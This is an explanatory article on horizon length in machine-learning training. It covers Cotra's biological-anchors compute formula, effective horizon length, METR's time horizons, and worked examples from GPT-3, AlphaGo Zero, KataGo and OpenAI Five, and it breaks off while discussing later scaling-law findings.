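# Horizon length in training: how the wait for feedback multiplies training compute

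## What horizon length is and what counts as feedback

In machine learning, horizon length is the number of sequential steps a model takes before it receives feedback on them. A language model that predicts the next word and is immediately given the correct one has a horizon of one step. A program that plays a board game and receives feedback only at the end, when it wins or loses, has a horizon of the whole game. Every step takes computation, so a longer horizon means more computation for each piece of feedback.

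Much of the argument about horizon length goes back to *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Cotra's largest source of uncertainty was a broad version of horizon length, for which she thought any value from one second of experience to several years was plausible.

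### How a model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. A forward pass is one run of the network, which turns an input into an output through successive layers of multiplication and addition. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it writes, each forward pass produces one more token.

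Training changes a network's parameters. The training program compares the network's output with some standard and computes a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. It works backwards through the network to find how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. These rates of change make up the gradient. One example gives an unreliable gradient, so the program averages over a batch of many examples, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which is called an update. Large training runs repeat this cycle many thousands of times.

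Researchers count the cost in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. In a simple network, Cotra notes, each parameter performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, which makes two FLOP. Computing the gradient costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Hence the usual rule of thumb: training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A model with a billion parameters spends about 6 billion FLOP on every token it trains on, and a run over 20 billion tokens comes to about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. (Some networks, image models especially, use each parameter many times in a single pass, and for them the figure is too low.)

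Language models get most of their general knowledge from pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a large body of text, and the text supplies the right answer every time. In reinforcement learning, the model acts without being given right answers, and the training program adjusts it according to rewards, which are numbers that score the results. One complete attempt at the task, such as a game of Go or one try at a programming problem, is called an episode. The reward may come after each action or only once, at the end of the episode.

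Feedback here means a number that enters the loss or the reward, since only that changes the model's parameters. A chess program receives the new position after every move, and a human player could learn a lot from seeing the position get worse, but it counts as feedback only if the training program turns it into such a number. The same task can therefore have very different horizon lengths, depending on how its designers score it. Cotra imagines training a model on ordinary work, such as writing text or code, with feedback at very long intervals. The model would spend the equivalent of a few years on a novel or a theorem before a human overseer judged the result.

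### Balancing a pole and running a company

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a research summary from the AI research institute Epoch, illustrates the range of horizon lengths with two human skills. Someone balancing a pole on one hand learns in under a second whether the last movement helped, while someone running a company may wait months or years to learn whether a decision was good. The summary puts the gap between the two horizons at up to eight orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100 million. That figure is reasonable, since a year has about 30 million seconds and a few years can therefore be 100 million or more times as long as a fraction of a second.

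Training the billion-parameter model takes about 6 billion FLOP per feedback signal if every token brings its own feedback. If feedback arrives only after 10,000 tokens, each signal takes about 60 trillion. Whether the model then needs as many signals as before is a separate, disputed question.

The months-or-years figure for learning to run a company describes how long the final outcome takes, and it may also overstate the wait for feedback behind most of the learning. In the discussion under *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, its author concedes that a person learning to run a company probably gets much of the relevant feedback far sooner. For example, a customer complains, or a new hire turns out badly within weeks. Nobody knows how to break the whole skill into these shorter loops, or how much weight each one deserves.

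It is also unclear whether horizon length describes a task or a training run. The distinction doesn't matter when a developer trains a model directly on the task, but modern language models are trained in several phases, each with its own horizon length. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* gives pretraining a horizon of one and says that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings as the reward, arguably has a longer one.

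### Effective horizon length

Cotra defined a quantity broader than a count of steps, called the effective horizon length. In the passage that AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* reproduces, it is the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, with a chosen degree of confidence, whether a perturbation (a small change to its parameters) has made it better or worse at its task. For example, if two copies of a model are identical except for a small change to one copy's parameters, the effective horizon length is how much data they would have to process, on average, before an observer could tell with that confidence which was better.

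Her unit for this is the subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. Epoch AI's explainer on the report repeats her example: people read three or four words of non-technical text per second, so one subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words. The unit therefore measures data, and a subjective year of reading is about 110 million words, however long the model takes to process them.

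The effective horizon is longer when an action's consequences are delayed. If they take 10,000 steps to play out, the action can't be properly judged after ten. Even when nothing unfolds over time, a model may have to read a lot of text before it gets a single piece of feedback. Epoch AI suggests that for a question asking whether a sentence is true or false, the effective horizon might be the length of the sentence, even though the answer is one word.

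Cotra's definition also covers the quality of the signal. The true measure of success may rarely be available, so training relies on a proxy, such as a rater's opinion of an answer that nobody has checked. If the rater is erratic, the model needs many ratings before the errors average out. A biased rater, such as one who always prefers the longer answer, is worse because they will mislead the training however many ratings they give.

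Chance can lengthen the horizon even when feedback is immediate. Suppose a model places bets that each resolve in one step, and a small change to its parameters would raise its winning rate from 50 to 60 per cent. It takes about 200 bets with each version for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If the change would raise the rate only from 50 to 51 per cent, it takes about 20,000 bets with each version, even though feedback still arrives after one step.

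Rare inputs have a similar effect. A driving model might meet an ambulance once in 10,000 trips. A change that affects only how it responds to ambulances will make no difference on nearly all of those trips, so the data from them can't show whether the change helped.

These factors push the effective horizon above the step count, but it can also fall well below it. Cotra gives the example of a model that handles customer-service calls. A cautious estimate would set its horizon at the length of a call, a few minutes. She expected it to be much shorter, because much of the learning goes into producing sensible English, where the horizon is close to one token, and because the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said.

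She has an artificial example that puts numbers on this. A simulated body with many actuators must learn to move, and it earns a reward of 1 only if it keeps moving left for 10,000 steps. Choosing the direction has a horizon of 10,000, but "keep going left" is a very simple thing to represent. Learning to move at all is hard and has a horizon near 1. If the hard skill accounts for N units of the learning and the simple one for M, the effective horizon of the whole problem might be something like

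(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M).

This comes to about 2 when N is 10,000 and M is 1, and about 5,000 when N and M are equal. So the same 10,000-step wait can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much of the learning requires it.

Cotra doubted how well the example applies to real training, because it is very hard to tell what share of a model's capacity goes to a given sub-skill, or whether dividing capacity that way makes sense. She found a partial real-world example in the video game Dota, where a match lasts about 20 minutes. OpenAI's Dota program learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its excellent short-range combat made up for mediocre whole-game strategy.

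The definition of effective horizon length doesn't specify the size of the perturbation or the level of confidence, and as the betting example shows, a small improvement takes far more data to detect than a large one. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing two training problems than for describing one in isolation.

### A third "horizon"

Since 2025 the word has had another meaning, which has largely displaced the older ones in public discussion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of four minutes succeeds half the time on tasks that take people four minutes. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's success to human completion time. The horizon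 measures the human labour a model can replace at that success rate, not how long the model itself works (METR, 2026).

A hypothetical training run illustrates all three quantities. Suppose a company trains a model on programming tasks and runs the tests only when the model has finished, after 20,000 tokens. The horizon length is 20,000 tokens. The effective horizon length could be many times longer if the tests are flaky or the important bugs are rare, or much shorter if most of what the model has to learn is local. After training, METR might find that the model completes half of the tasks that take a programmer four hours. The four hours measure what the finished model can do and can't be calculated from the 20,000 tokens.

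METR's time horizon is easily confused with Cotra's horizon length. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay sceptical of METR's measure, calls it "horizon length". AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses Cotra's definition to explain METR's results, and adds in a footnote that her definition differs somewhat from its own. The group connects the two measures by arguing that models struggle with long tasks because developers have trained them overwhelmingly on short ones, which take little compute to run and are easy to grade. When METR's trend was new, the group roughly guessed that the training mix was perhaps 90 per cent next-token prediction, 9 per cent simple coding problems and short essays, and 1 per cent everything else. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't provide a way to convert one measure into the other, because a model with a time horizon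 of hours may have learned mostly from feedback on single tokens.

### Compute and elapsed time

In Cotra's estimate, the effective horizon length multiplies training compute, the total number of FLOP. It does not multiply the number of days training lasts, although the phrase "waiting for feedback" suggests that it does.

A training run that needs 10,000 ten-minute episodes takes 69 days if one machine runs them one after another, or 100 minutes if a thousand machines run them in parallel. The FLOP are the same either way, because the model still processes every step of every episode. Developers can shorten the run by adding hardware, but they can reduce the FLOP only by processing fewer steps or using a smaller model.

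The compute needed for training depends on how much the model processes before feedback arrives, and hardly at all on how much calendar time passes. If a model sends off a request and processes nothing until the reply comes a week later, the week adds almost no FLOP. But if a video game is changed to show a blank screen after every frame, a model that has to process each blank screen does about twice the work between rewards, even though the game contains nothing new to learn.

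Calendar time does matter at the longest horizons. Parallel machines can run many episodes at once, but they cannot shorten any single episode, and each update has to wait for the episodes it uses to finish. If a model ran at human speed and each episode lasted three years, a hundred sequential updates would take 300 years.

Cotra therefore remarks that very long horizons would work only with a model that runs far faster than a person. She took 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second as roughly human speed and expected the long-horizon case to need thousands per second. Her novel-writing model gets through a few subjective years in perhaps a few hours of real time, a speed-up of nearly ten thousand. At that rate the hundred updates would take less than two weeks. The model's environment would have to run at the same speed, which a simulation can do but a person cannot, so human interaction could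 supply only a tiny proportion of the model's data.

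## Feedback per token and feedback per game: GPT-3 and Go

The usual example of a short horizon is GPT-3, a language model that the AI company OpenAI introduced in 2020, and the usual example of a long one is the board game Go. In pretraining, GPT-3 received feedback, in the form of a loss, on every token of text. A Go program that learns only from results receives feedback once per game, after 150 moves or more. This comparison describes few real Go programs, because the best-known ones learned from much more than results.

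### A loss for every token

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. At each token, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 1/2 gives 1, and 1/1,024 gives 10. The feedback is therefore graded, and the loss falls whenever the network gives the right token a slightly higher probability, even if its best guess is still wrong.

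GPT-3 trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. It predicts each token from the ones before it, so each sequence yields about 2,048 losses. The 300 billion training tokens fill about 146 million sequences. Once the batches had grown to their full size, each update averaged the losses over 3.2 million tokens, so the whole run took somewhat more than 94,000 updates.

The compute follows from the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Using the exact count of 174.6 billion parameters:

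6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

(This leaves out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, which Brown and colleagues estimate is usually less than 10 per cent of the total.) Dividing the compute by the number of tokens gives about a trillion FLOP for each loss. The team also trained seven smaller models on the same number of tokens. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, received as many feedback signals as GPT-3 but used about one 1,400th of the compute. The compute per signal therefore depends on the size of the model as well as on the horizon.

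### One result for every game

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual length of a game as 150 moves. Suppose a network plays both sides, chooses each move with one forward pass, and learns only from who won. A game then takes 150 forward passes and gives the network one result to learn from.

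GPT-3's training used 300 billion forward passes, each of which produced a loss. The same number of passes would give this program 2 billion game results. If its network were as large as GPT-3, each result would take about 157 trillion FLOP, and 300 billion results would take 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 150 times GPT-3's training compute. The true figure would be about a third higher, because the program has to play each game before it can train on it, whereas GPT-3's text already existed.

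The training program can attach the result to all 150 moves, but this still provides only one signal, because every move by the winner gets the same label, including the blunders. The result of an even game carries at most one bit of information. GPT-3's losses aren't fully independent of one another, since neighbouring tokens share most of their context, but each is measured against its own right answer.

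AI Futures Project makes a similar comparison between language and video games. A developer can easily train a model on a billion next-token predictions. A billion video games at ten hours each would take ten billion hours, and there aren't a billion video games. Go at least has no shortage of games, because a program can play against itself for as long as its developers can pay for the computers.

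### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, a program built by the AI laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In one stage of its training, it played against earlier versions of itself, and its only reward came at the end of each game, for winning or losing. This stage used a policy gradient, a method that makes the moves from won games more probable and the moves from lost games less probable.

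Before that, however, AlphaGo had learned to predict the moves of strong human players. A recorded game supplies a right answer at every move, much as a text does at every token. AlphaGo could already play well when it began learning from the results of games, so its success doesn't show that a network could learn Go from results alone, or how much compute that would take.

DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games and started from random play. It learned from its own searches as well as from game results. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the method, which Wu built on for his own program, KataGo. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with a tree search. The search adds positions to the tree one at a time, and each addition is called a playout. For each new position, the network predicts which moves are good and who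 will win. The search then gives more playouts to moves that the network favours and moves that have led to promising positions. By the end, each move's share of the playouts is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, so the network is trained to predict those shares.

For a single position the loss is

L = −c log ẑ − Σ π(m) log π̂(m),

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here ẑ is the probability that the network gave to the actual result of the game, and c is a constant, 1.5 in KataGo. The sum runs over the possible moves m, where π(m) is the share of playouts that went to a move and π̂(m) is the probability that the network gave it. The result is the same for every position in the game. The playout shares are new at every move, and they are ready before the opponent has replied.

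The wait for feedback on a move thus falls from a whole game to a single turn. Cotra cites AlphaGo Zero as an example of a program that learned a seemingly long-horizon problem as a short-horizon one, by imitating the output of its own slower reasoning (a general method called expert iteration). The long horizon doesn't disappear entirely, because the search depends on the network's predictions of who will win, and the network learns to make those predictions from finished games.

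The shorter wait also took more compute per signal. AlphaZero, a successor that uses the same method, ran 800 playouts per move. Each playout requires roughly one forward pass, so a target for one move took about 800 passes, over five times as many as the simple program uses for a whole game. The search therefore gives fewer signals per forward pass than learning from results alone. But its targets are much more informative, because each one compares many possible moves in the same position, while a result is a single bit about all 150 moves. A program with a shorter horizon can therefore use more compute per signal and still learn more from the same total compute.

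### KataGo's extra targets

Wu identified game results as the scarce feedback in this kind of training. The network gets a target for every move it searches but only one noisy win or loss per game. A deeper search improves the move targets but uses compute that could have gone into playing more games.

KataGo handled this conflict by varying the size of its searches. At the start of its main run, it capped the search tree at 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and at 100 on the rest, and trained only on the turns with the full search. The average is 225 positions per turn, so the same compute produces about 2.7 times as many games as a full search on every turn would, but a third fewer move targets.

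The main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, or about 57 positions per result. If a quarter of the turns became training positions, the average game lasted about 230 turns, even though some games were on smaller boards. The games may have been this long because programs play on in positions where people would resign. At that length, results alone would provide less feedback per turn than the 150-move calculation suggests.

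Besides who won, KataGo also learned to predict the final score and ownership, meaning which player controlled each point of the board at the end of the game. On a full-sized board, ownership gives 361 answers, compared with one from the result.

To explain why this should help, Wu gives the example of a program that loses mainly because it has misjudged one region of the board. The result alone doesn't show which region that was. With the ownership target, the error is large in that region and small elsewhere, so the network should need fewer games to correct the mistake. More generally, he suggests that when an outcome is made up of smaller events, or closely tied to them, training a network to predict those events as well is likely to help.

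Wu measured what each technique contributed by repeating the training without it, for about two days each time. He rated the resulting programs in Elo, a scale on which a 190-point lead means winning about three games in four.

| Technique removed | Elo after about two days | Training time relative to full KataGo for the same Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65 |
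| Network layers that pool information from the whole board | 1153 | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and optimisations | 1168 | 1.55 |
| Varied search effort | 1242 | 1.37 |
| Extra target predicting the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30 |
| Forced exploration, with bad moves pruned from the targets | 1276 | 1.25 |

Removing the ownership and score targets slowed training the most. Four of the six techniques change the feedback rather than the network or its inputs, and if their effects multiply, they make training about 3.7 times faster. Wu calls his factors approximate, and the runs were short. He suspected the total was an underestimate because several techniques were still becoming more valuable when the runs ended. None of the runs removed the move targets from the search, so the table can't show how much slower training would have been if wins and losses were KataGo's only feedback.

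The ownership and score targets arrive at the end of the game, just as the result does, so the program still plays the same number of moves before it gets feedback. But the network can learn more from that feedback, which in Cotra's terms shortens the effective horizon.

### OpenAI Five's three-minute horizon

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's program for it, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in 2019. According to Berner and colleagues, a match lasts about 45 minutes. The program acted about 7.5 times per second, or roughly 20,000 times per match, which is over 100 times the number of moves in a game of Go.

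The horizon over which it learned was much shorter because of discounting, a standard technique that makes later rewards count for less. A reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a number slightly below 1 called the discount factor. Berner and colleagues define the resulting horizon as

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. In one experiment their starting agent had a γ of 0.9993 and a horizon of 180 seconds, or about 1,350 steps. A reward 180 seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and one 45 minutes away for less than a millionth. At the start of a match, winning it therefore had almost no direct influence on what the program learned.

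The program could still learn to win because the team also rewarded events along the way, such as character deaths and resources collected. They chose these rewards based on their knowledge of the game and found them important for successful training. The network also learned to predict the reward still to come, which let the team train on parts of unfinished matches. The machines running the matches sent data every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play.

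Early in the project, these machines had waited for each match to finish. The matches ran at about half speed and took up to two hours. By the time the data arrived, the parameters had changed thousands of times, and Berner and colleagues described the gradients as "often useless or destructive".

A longer horizon did help a program that could already play well. The team continued training an agent from the 180-second horizon at several others. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains diminished. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, which corresponds to 14 minutes, still only about a third of a match. The figures probably come from different stages of the project, since the team adjusted the horizon during training.

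OpenAI gives longer figures than Cotra for both the horizon and the match, but in both sets of figures the horizon is a small fraction of the match. Cotra's explanation is that strong short-range combat made up for weaker strategy. Berner and colleagues provide some support for this, describing a program that relied heavily on large group battles. The program also didn't have to learn some arguably strategic choices, because hand-written scripts fixed the order in which characters bought items.

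But the improvement at longer horizons suggests that the program was learning something about consequences several minutes later. When it was behind, the final version also avoided fights and gathered resources, which looks like strategy. Berner and colleagues say that its style of play is hard to analyse rigorously, so Cotra's explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Does GPT-3 have a horizon length?

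Some readers of Cotra's report have objected that "the horizon length of GPT-3" is a category error, because horizon length is a property of a task and GPT-3 can do many tasks. A forecaster would want different dates for when a network will match people at summarising documents and when one could work as a personal assistant, even if both networks had the same pretraining. In Cotra's model, only horizon length could plausibly account for the difference. If horizon length describes the pretraining instead, the forecast has to represent the difficulty of the task in some other way.

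Another part of the objection is that GPT-3 trained on long passages. It could take in 2,048 tokens at once, and it trained on more than 100 million sequences of that length. On this view, it would be unsurprising if GPT-3 could do some tasks with horizons in the thousands of tokens, and its success at them would not be evidence that a horizon of one token is enough.

Cotra's definition can describe a training run as well as a task. She mentions both when she describes GPT-3's effective horizon as relatively short "on downstream tasks", meaning the tasks people give the model after training. She notes that most of these would take a person less than a minute.

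The long passages are weaker evidence than they seem. Brown and colleagues filled every 2,048-token sequence, packing several documents into one when they were short, so many sequences were not continuous passages. A long passage also doesn't mean a long wait for feedback. Suppose a character's name appears at token 10 of a story and the network needs it to predict token 1,900. The loss arrives as soon as the network makes that prediction, and its gradient also adjusts how the network processed token 10. The network learns a connection across 1,890 tokens while receiving feedback on every token.

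GPT-3 learned connections of this kind, at least over the length of a paragraph. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to predict the last word of a passage, and it needs the preceding paragraph to do so. GPT-3 scored 76 per cent without any examples, compared with a previous best of 68 per cent.

But few tokens depend on something far back in the text. If only one token in 1,000 tests whether the model has kept track of a character, the effective horizon for that skill might be closer to 1,000 tokens than to one. Cotra therefore expects language models to make more mistakes in the logic of a long narrative than in grammar.

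Reading a long passage also differs from carrying out a long task in how mistakes affect what follows. When GPT-3 gave a high probability to the wrong word in pretraining, its loss went up and the text continued with the right word. A Go program that makes a bad move has to play on from the resulting position. Pretraining therefore gave GPT-3 practice in using information from far back in a text, but not in recovering from its own mistakes, which it has to do when it writes an essay.

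The objection is therefore right that a task can have a long horizon even if the model doing it learned from feedback on every token. A 2,000-token essay that receives a single grade has a horizon of 2,000 tokens, but pretraining can teach much of the skill it requires with a horizon of one. If a task is scored when it ends, the model waits for feedback for at most the number of steps in the task. Developers can shorten the wait if they have a source of earlier feedback, such as existing human-written text or a search that uses hundreds of forward passes per move. Noise can still make the effective horizon longer than the task.

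## The formula that turns horizon length into compute

Cotra's report turns a wait for feedback into FLOP by multiplication. A model needs a certain number of pieces of feedback, each piece takes a certain amount of experience, and each second of experience takes a certain amount of computation. In Cotra's notation:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the number of subjective seconds in one effective horizon, and P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that relate a model's size to the data it needs. K × P^α is the number of effective horizons the model must go through in training, or data points in ordinary machine-learning terms.

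Suppose a model performs 10^12 FLOP per subjective second and needs a million data points, each ten seconds long. Training it takes 10^19 FLOP. If each data point were twenty seconds long, training would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

The hard part is deciding what counts as one data point. When Filan (2021) interviewed Cotra about the report in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said it could be a single word, a ten-minute game of StarCraft, or an hour spent on a difficult maths problem before checking the answer in the back of the book. At the extreme, it could be an animal's life, with reproduction as the only feedback.

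### What the units mean

One reader of the draft complained that the units of effective horizon length were unclear. It is defined as an amount of data, which suggests a unit of information, but the report measures it in subjective seconds. In the formula, H is in subjective seconds per data point.

These descriptions are compatible, because a subjective second is itself an amount of data. At three or four words per subjective second, a horizon of 100 words is the same as a horizon of about 30 subjective seconds. The formula says "per horizon" because it also counts horizons, just as a runner's total distance is the metres per lap times the number of laps. With the units written out:

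(FLOP / subjective second) × (subjective seconds / horizon) × horizons = FLOP.

The subjective second cancels out of the formula. If it meant seven words instead of three and a half, F would double, H would halve, and the compute per data point would stay the same. Someone who already knows the model's size can leave out the subjective second and multiply the FLOP per token by the number of tokens per horizon.

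Cotra couldn't leave it out, because she was estimating the training compute for a model that nobody had built. She based F on the human brain, whose computation is measured per second, not per token. The reader's complaint has some force here, because a second of human experience includes sights, sounds and touch as well as words, and it isn't obvious that three or four words are an equal amount of data. If a language model's subjective second ought to contain ten times as many words, the horizon of a 1,000-word task and the compute estimate would both be a tenth as large.

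The definition of horizon length involves small changes to the model's parameters, even though the formula only needs the seconds of experience per data point, because most tasks don't come divided into data points. A data point for a customer-service model could be a word, a reply or a whole call. In principle, the amount of data needed to judge a small change determines which to use, assuming that if judging a change takes twice as much data, so does the whole training run. In practice this amount is very hard to measure, and Cotra chose her values of H by judgement.

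### F and P: from the brain to a model

F begins with an estimate of the brain's computing power by Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires roughly once a second. Carlsmith's central estimate assumes 1 to 10 FLOP per firing, which gives about 10^15 FLOP per second. Neurons also process signals internally, but synapses outnumber them by about a thousand to one, so this processing would make up most of the total only if each neuron did more than a thousand times as much computing as a synapse. Some people think the brain is too complicated for such a simple estimate, and Cotra treated the figure as uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude.

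She then adjusted her central figure for the brain, as she explained to Filan. A transformative model wouldn't have to do everything a brain does, which might lower the figure by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (cameras are bulkier than eyes and have fewer effective pixels), which might raise it by a factor of a hundred. The net result is F = 10^16, ten times the brain figure.

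Cotra derives P from F. She says typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, and a model working at human speed needs 0.1 to 10 passes per second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F = 10^16 could have anywhere from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She chose a ratio of about 30, giving P = 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. She leaned towards the higher ratios because a model with fewer parameters needs less data, so researchers have a reason to get more computation out of each parameter.

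A model built like GPT-3 would have a much lower ratio, about 6, because it performs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and processes about three tokens per subjective second. With F still at 10^16, P would be about 1.7 × 10^15, and the model would need about four times as many data points.

Since P depends on F, an error in F enters the formula twice. With α at 0.8, a tenfold increase in F multiplies the total by 10^1.8, or about 63, while a tenfold increase in H multiplies it by ten. This helps explain why Cotra told Filan that the brain's computing power was the most important number to get right and the effective horizon the second most important. H still contributes more uncertainty, because its range from one second to one year covers 7.5 orders of magnitude, while an uncertainty of two orders of magnitude in F becomes 3.6 in the total.

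### K and α: how much data a model needs

K × P^α is a scaling law, a fitted formula that here relates the amount of data to model size. Cotra estimated K and α in the second part of her report, using what Epoch AI describes as a mix of machine-learning theory and empirical considerations. She gave each a range of values, but her worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. Because α is below 1, data grows more slowly than model size. At α = 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as many data points.

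The main experimental evidence in 2020 came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper published that year by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and found that a model with P parameters needs roughly 5,000 × P^0.74 tokens to avoid overfitting (fitting the training text so closely that the model does worse on new text). A model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data.

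Theory suggests a somewhat higher exponent. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* cites bounds from statistical learning theory and results for some simple networks, which suggest that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, so α would equal 1. Cotra's 0.8 lies between theory and experiment, closer to experiment.

K also covers the ordinary noise in training. Cotra explained this to Filan with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If a model got feedback on only 10 per cent of the images, it would need more images, but it could still process them in parallel. When making a pot of coffee, by contrast, the feedback may be clear, but it comes only after several steps that have to happen in order.

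She was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as the existing ones behind her scaling law, but not that their horizons would be about as long, because horizons had been growing. The discount rates that researchers used for Atari games in 2015 implied a horizon of about 7 seconds, and those for Dota and StarCraft in 2020 implied 5 to 10 minutes. So she left noise in K and gave the horizon its own factor. This factor is narrower than her formal definition of the effective horizon, which noise also lengthens, so anyone who applies the formula has to avoid counting the same noise in both K and H.

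The formula leaves out the FLOP needed to compute gradients, which roughly triple the total. A factor of three is small compared with the uncertainty in H, but it matters when checking the formula against a real model. For GPT-3, with a horizon of one token, the formula gives 1.7 trillion data points at about 350 billion FLOP each, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's training actually took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The two figures are close partly by luck, because GPT-3 trained on less than a fifth as much data as the formula gives but used three times as many FLOP per token.

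### Learning a new video game

Cotra used the formula to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. This would require meta-learning, where ordinary training produces a model that can then learn new skills through its own internal process. Testing whether a change has made such a model a better learner requires letting it learn something. A person needs several hours of play to get good at a new game, and Cotra set H at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds.

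For the model's size she looked to animals. She assumed it would have to be larger than the equivalent of a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, which she put at 10^12 FLOP per second. This gave her F = 10^11 and P = 3 × 10^9, both as minimums. The calculation then has three steps:

- Number of data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10.
- Compute per data point: 10^11 × 3,600 = 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP.
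- Total: about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which she rounds to 2 × 10^25.

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price she called optimistic for 2020, training would cost about $200 million.

The report prints the formula with 10^11 as the number of parameters, which would give 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP and a cost of nearly $4 billion instead of the stated result. Getting the stated result requires 3 × 10^9 parameters, the figure the report gives just before the formula. That figure also fits Cotra's usual ratio of F to P, which is about 30. The printed 10^11 is probably the value of F, entered by mistake in place of P.

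The horizon accounts for nearly all of the cost. With H at one second, the same model would take 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP to train, or about $65,000. With H at one hour, the model has to play for 65 billion hours, or 7.4 million years. By Cotra's count, DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play.

Cotra concluded that it was unsurprising that nobody had built such a model by 2020, since it would cost a lot and not be very valuable. The estimate is consistent with that explanation but weak evidence for it, because she guessed both the horizon and the size of the model. A horizon of one minute would have lowered her cost estimate to about $4 million.

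### From one second to one year

For a transformative model, F = 10^16 and P = 3 × 10^14 give 6.5 × 10^14 data points. The compute then depends only on how long each data point is.

| What one data point might be | H in subjective seconds | Total experience in subjective years | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four words of text | 1 | 21 million | 6.5 × 10^30 |
| A ten-minute game | 600 | 12 billion | 3.9 × 10^33 |
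| An hour on a maths problem | 3,600 | 74 billion | 2.3 × 10^34 |
| A year of work | 3.2 × 10^7 | 650 trillion | 2.0 × 10^38 |

These totals use single values where Cotra used probability distributions, but they cover about the same range as her medians, which run from roughly 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on the horizon. Even the lowest figure is about 20 million times GPT-3's training compute.

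H multiplies the total compute but does not change the exponent. Moving from a one-second to a one-year horizon multiplies training compute by 32 million, whether the model has a billion parameters or a quadrillion. Because F grows with P, a model ten times larger needs 63 times as much compute at any horizon. A developer with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to choose between a longer horizon and a larger model. The compute that would train 3 × 10^14 parameters at a one-second horizon would train only about 2 × 10^10 at a one-year horizon, a model 15,000 times smaller.

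This depends on α being the same for every task, which *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* includes in its statement of the hypothesis. If α were higher for tasks with long horizons, a long horizon would multiply training compute by a larger factor for larger models. Raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 while keeping K fixed increases the data by a factor of 9 for the video-game model and 28 for the transformative model.

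The formula also depends on data growing linearly with the horizon. A reader of the draft asked where this assumption came from and suggested that the true relationship might be a logarithm, a root or an exponential. If compute grew with the square root of H, a one-year horizon would require about 5,600 times as much as a one-second horizon, instead of 32 million times.

Cotra agreed that this was an important uncertainty. She thought it had implicitly led her to give more weight both to short horizons and to the possibility that training would need more compute than any of her hypotheses predicted. She still expected linear growth in clean, artificial cases, such as the video game with added blank screens, where it is almost guaranteed. But a year-long project differs from a one-minute task in much more than the number of steps, so the blank-screen case is weak evidence that the project's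 data requirements would also grow linearly.

### If data grows in proportion to parameters

Two years after Cotra's report, DeepMind researchers found that language models needed more data than the earlier scaling laws implied. Kaplan and colleagues had also worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-3, which is why the model was trained on so few tokens for its size.

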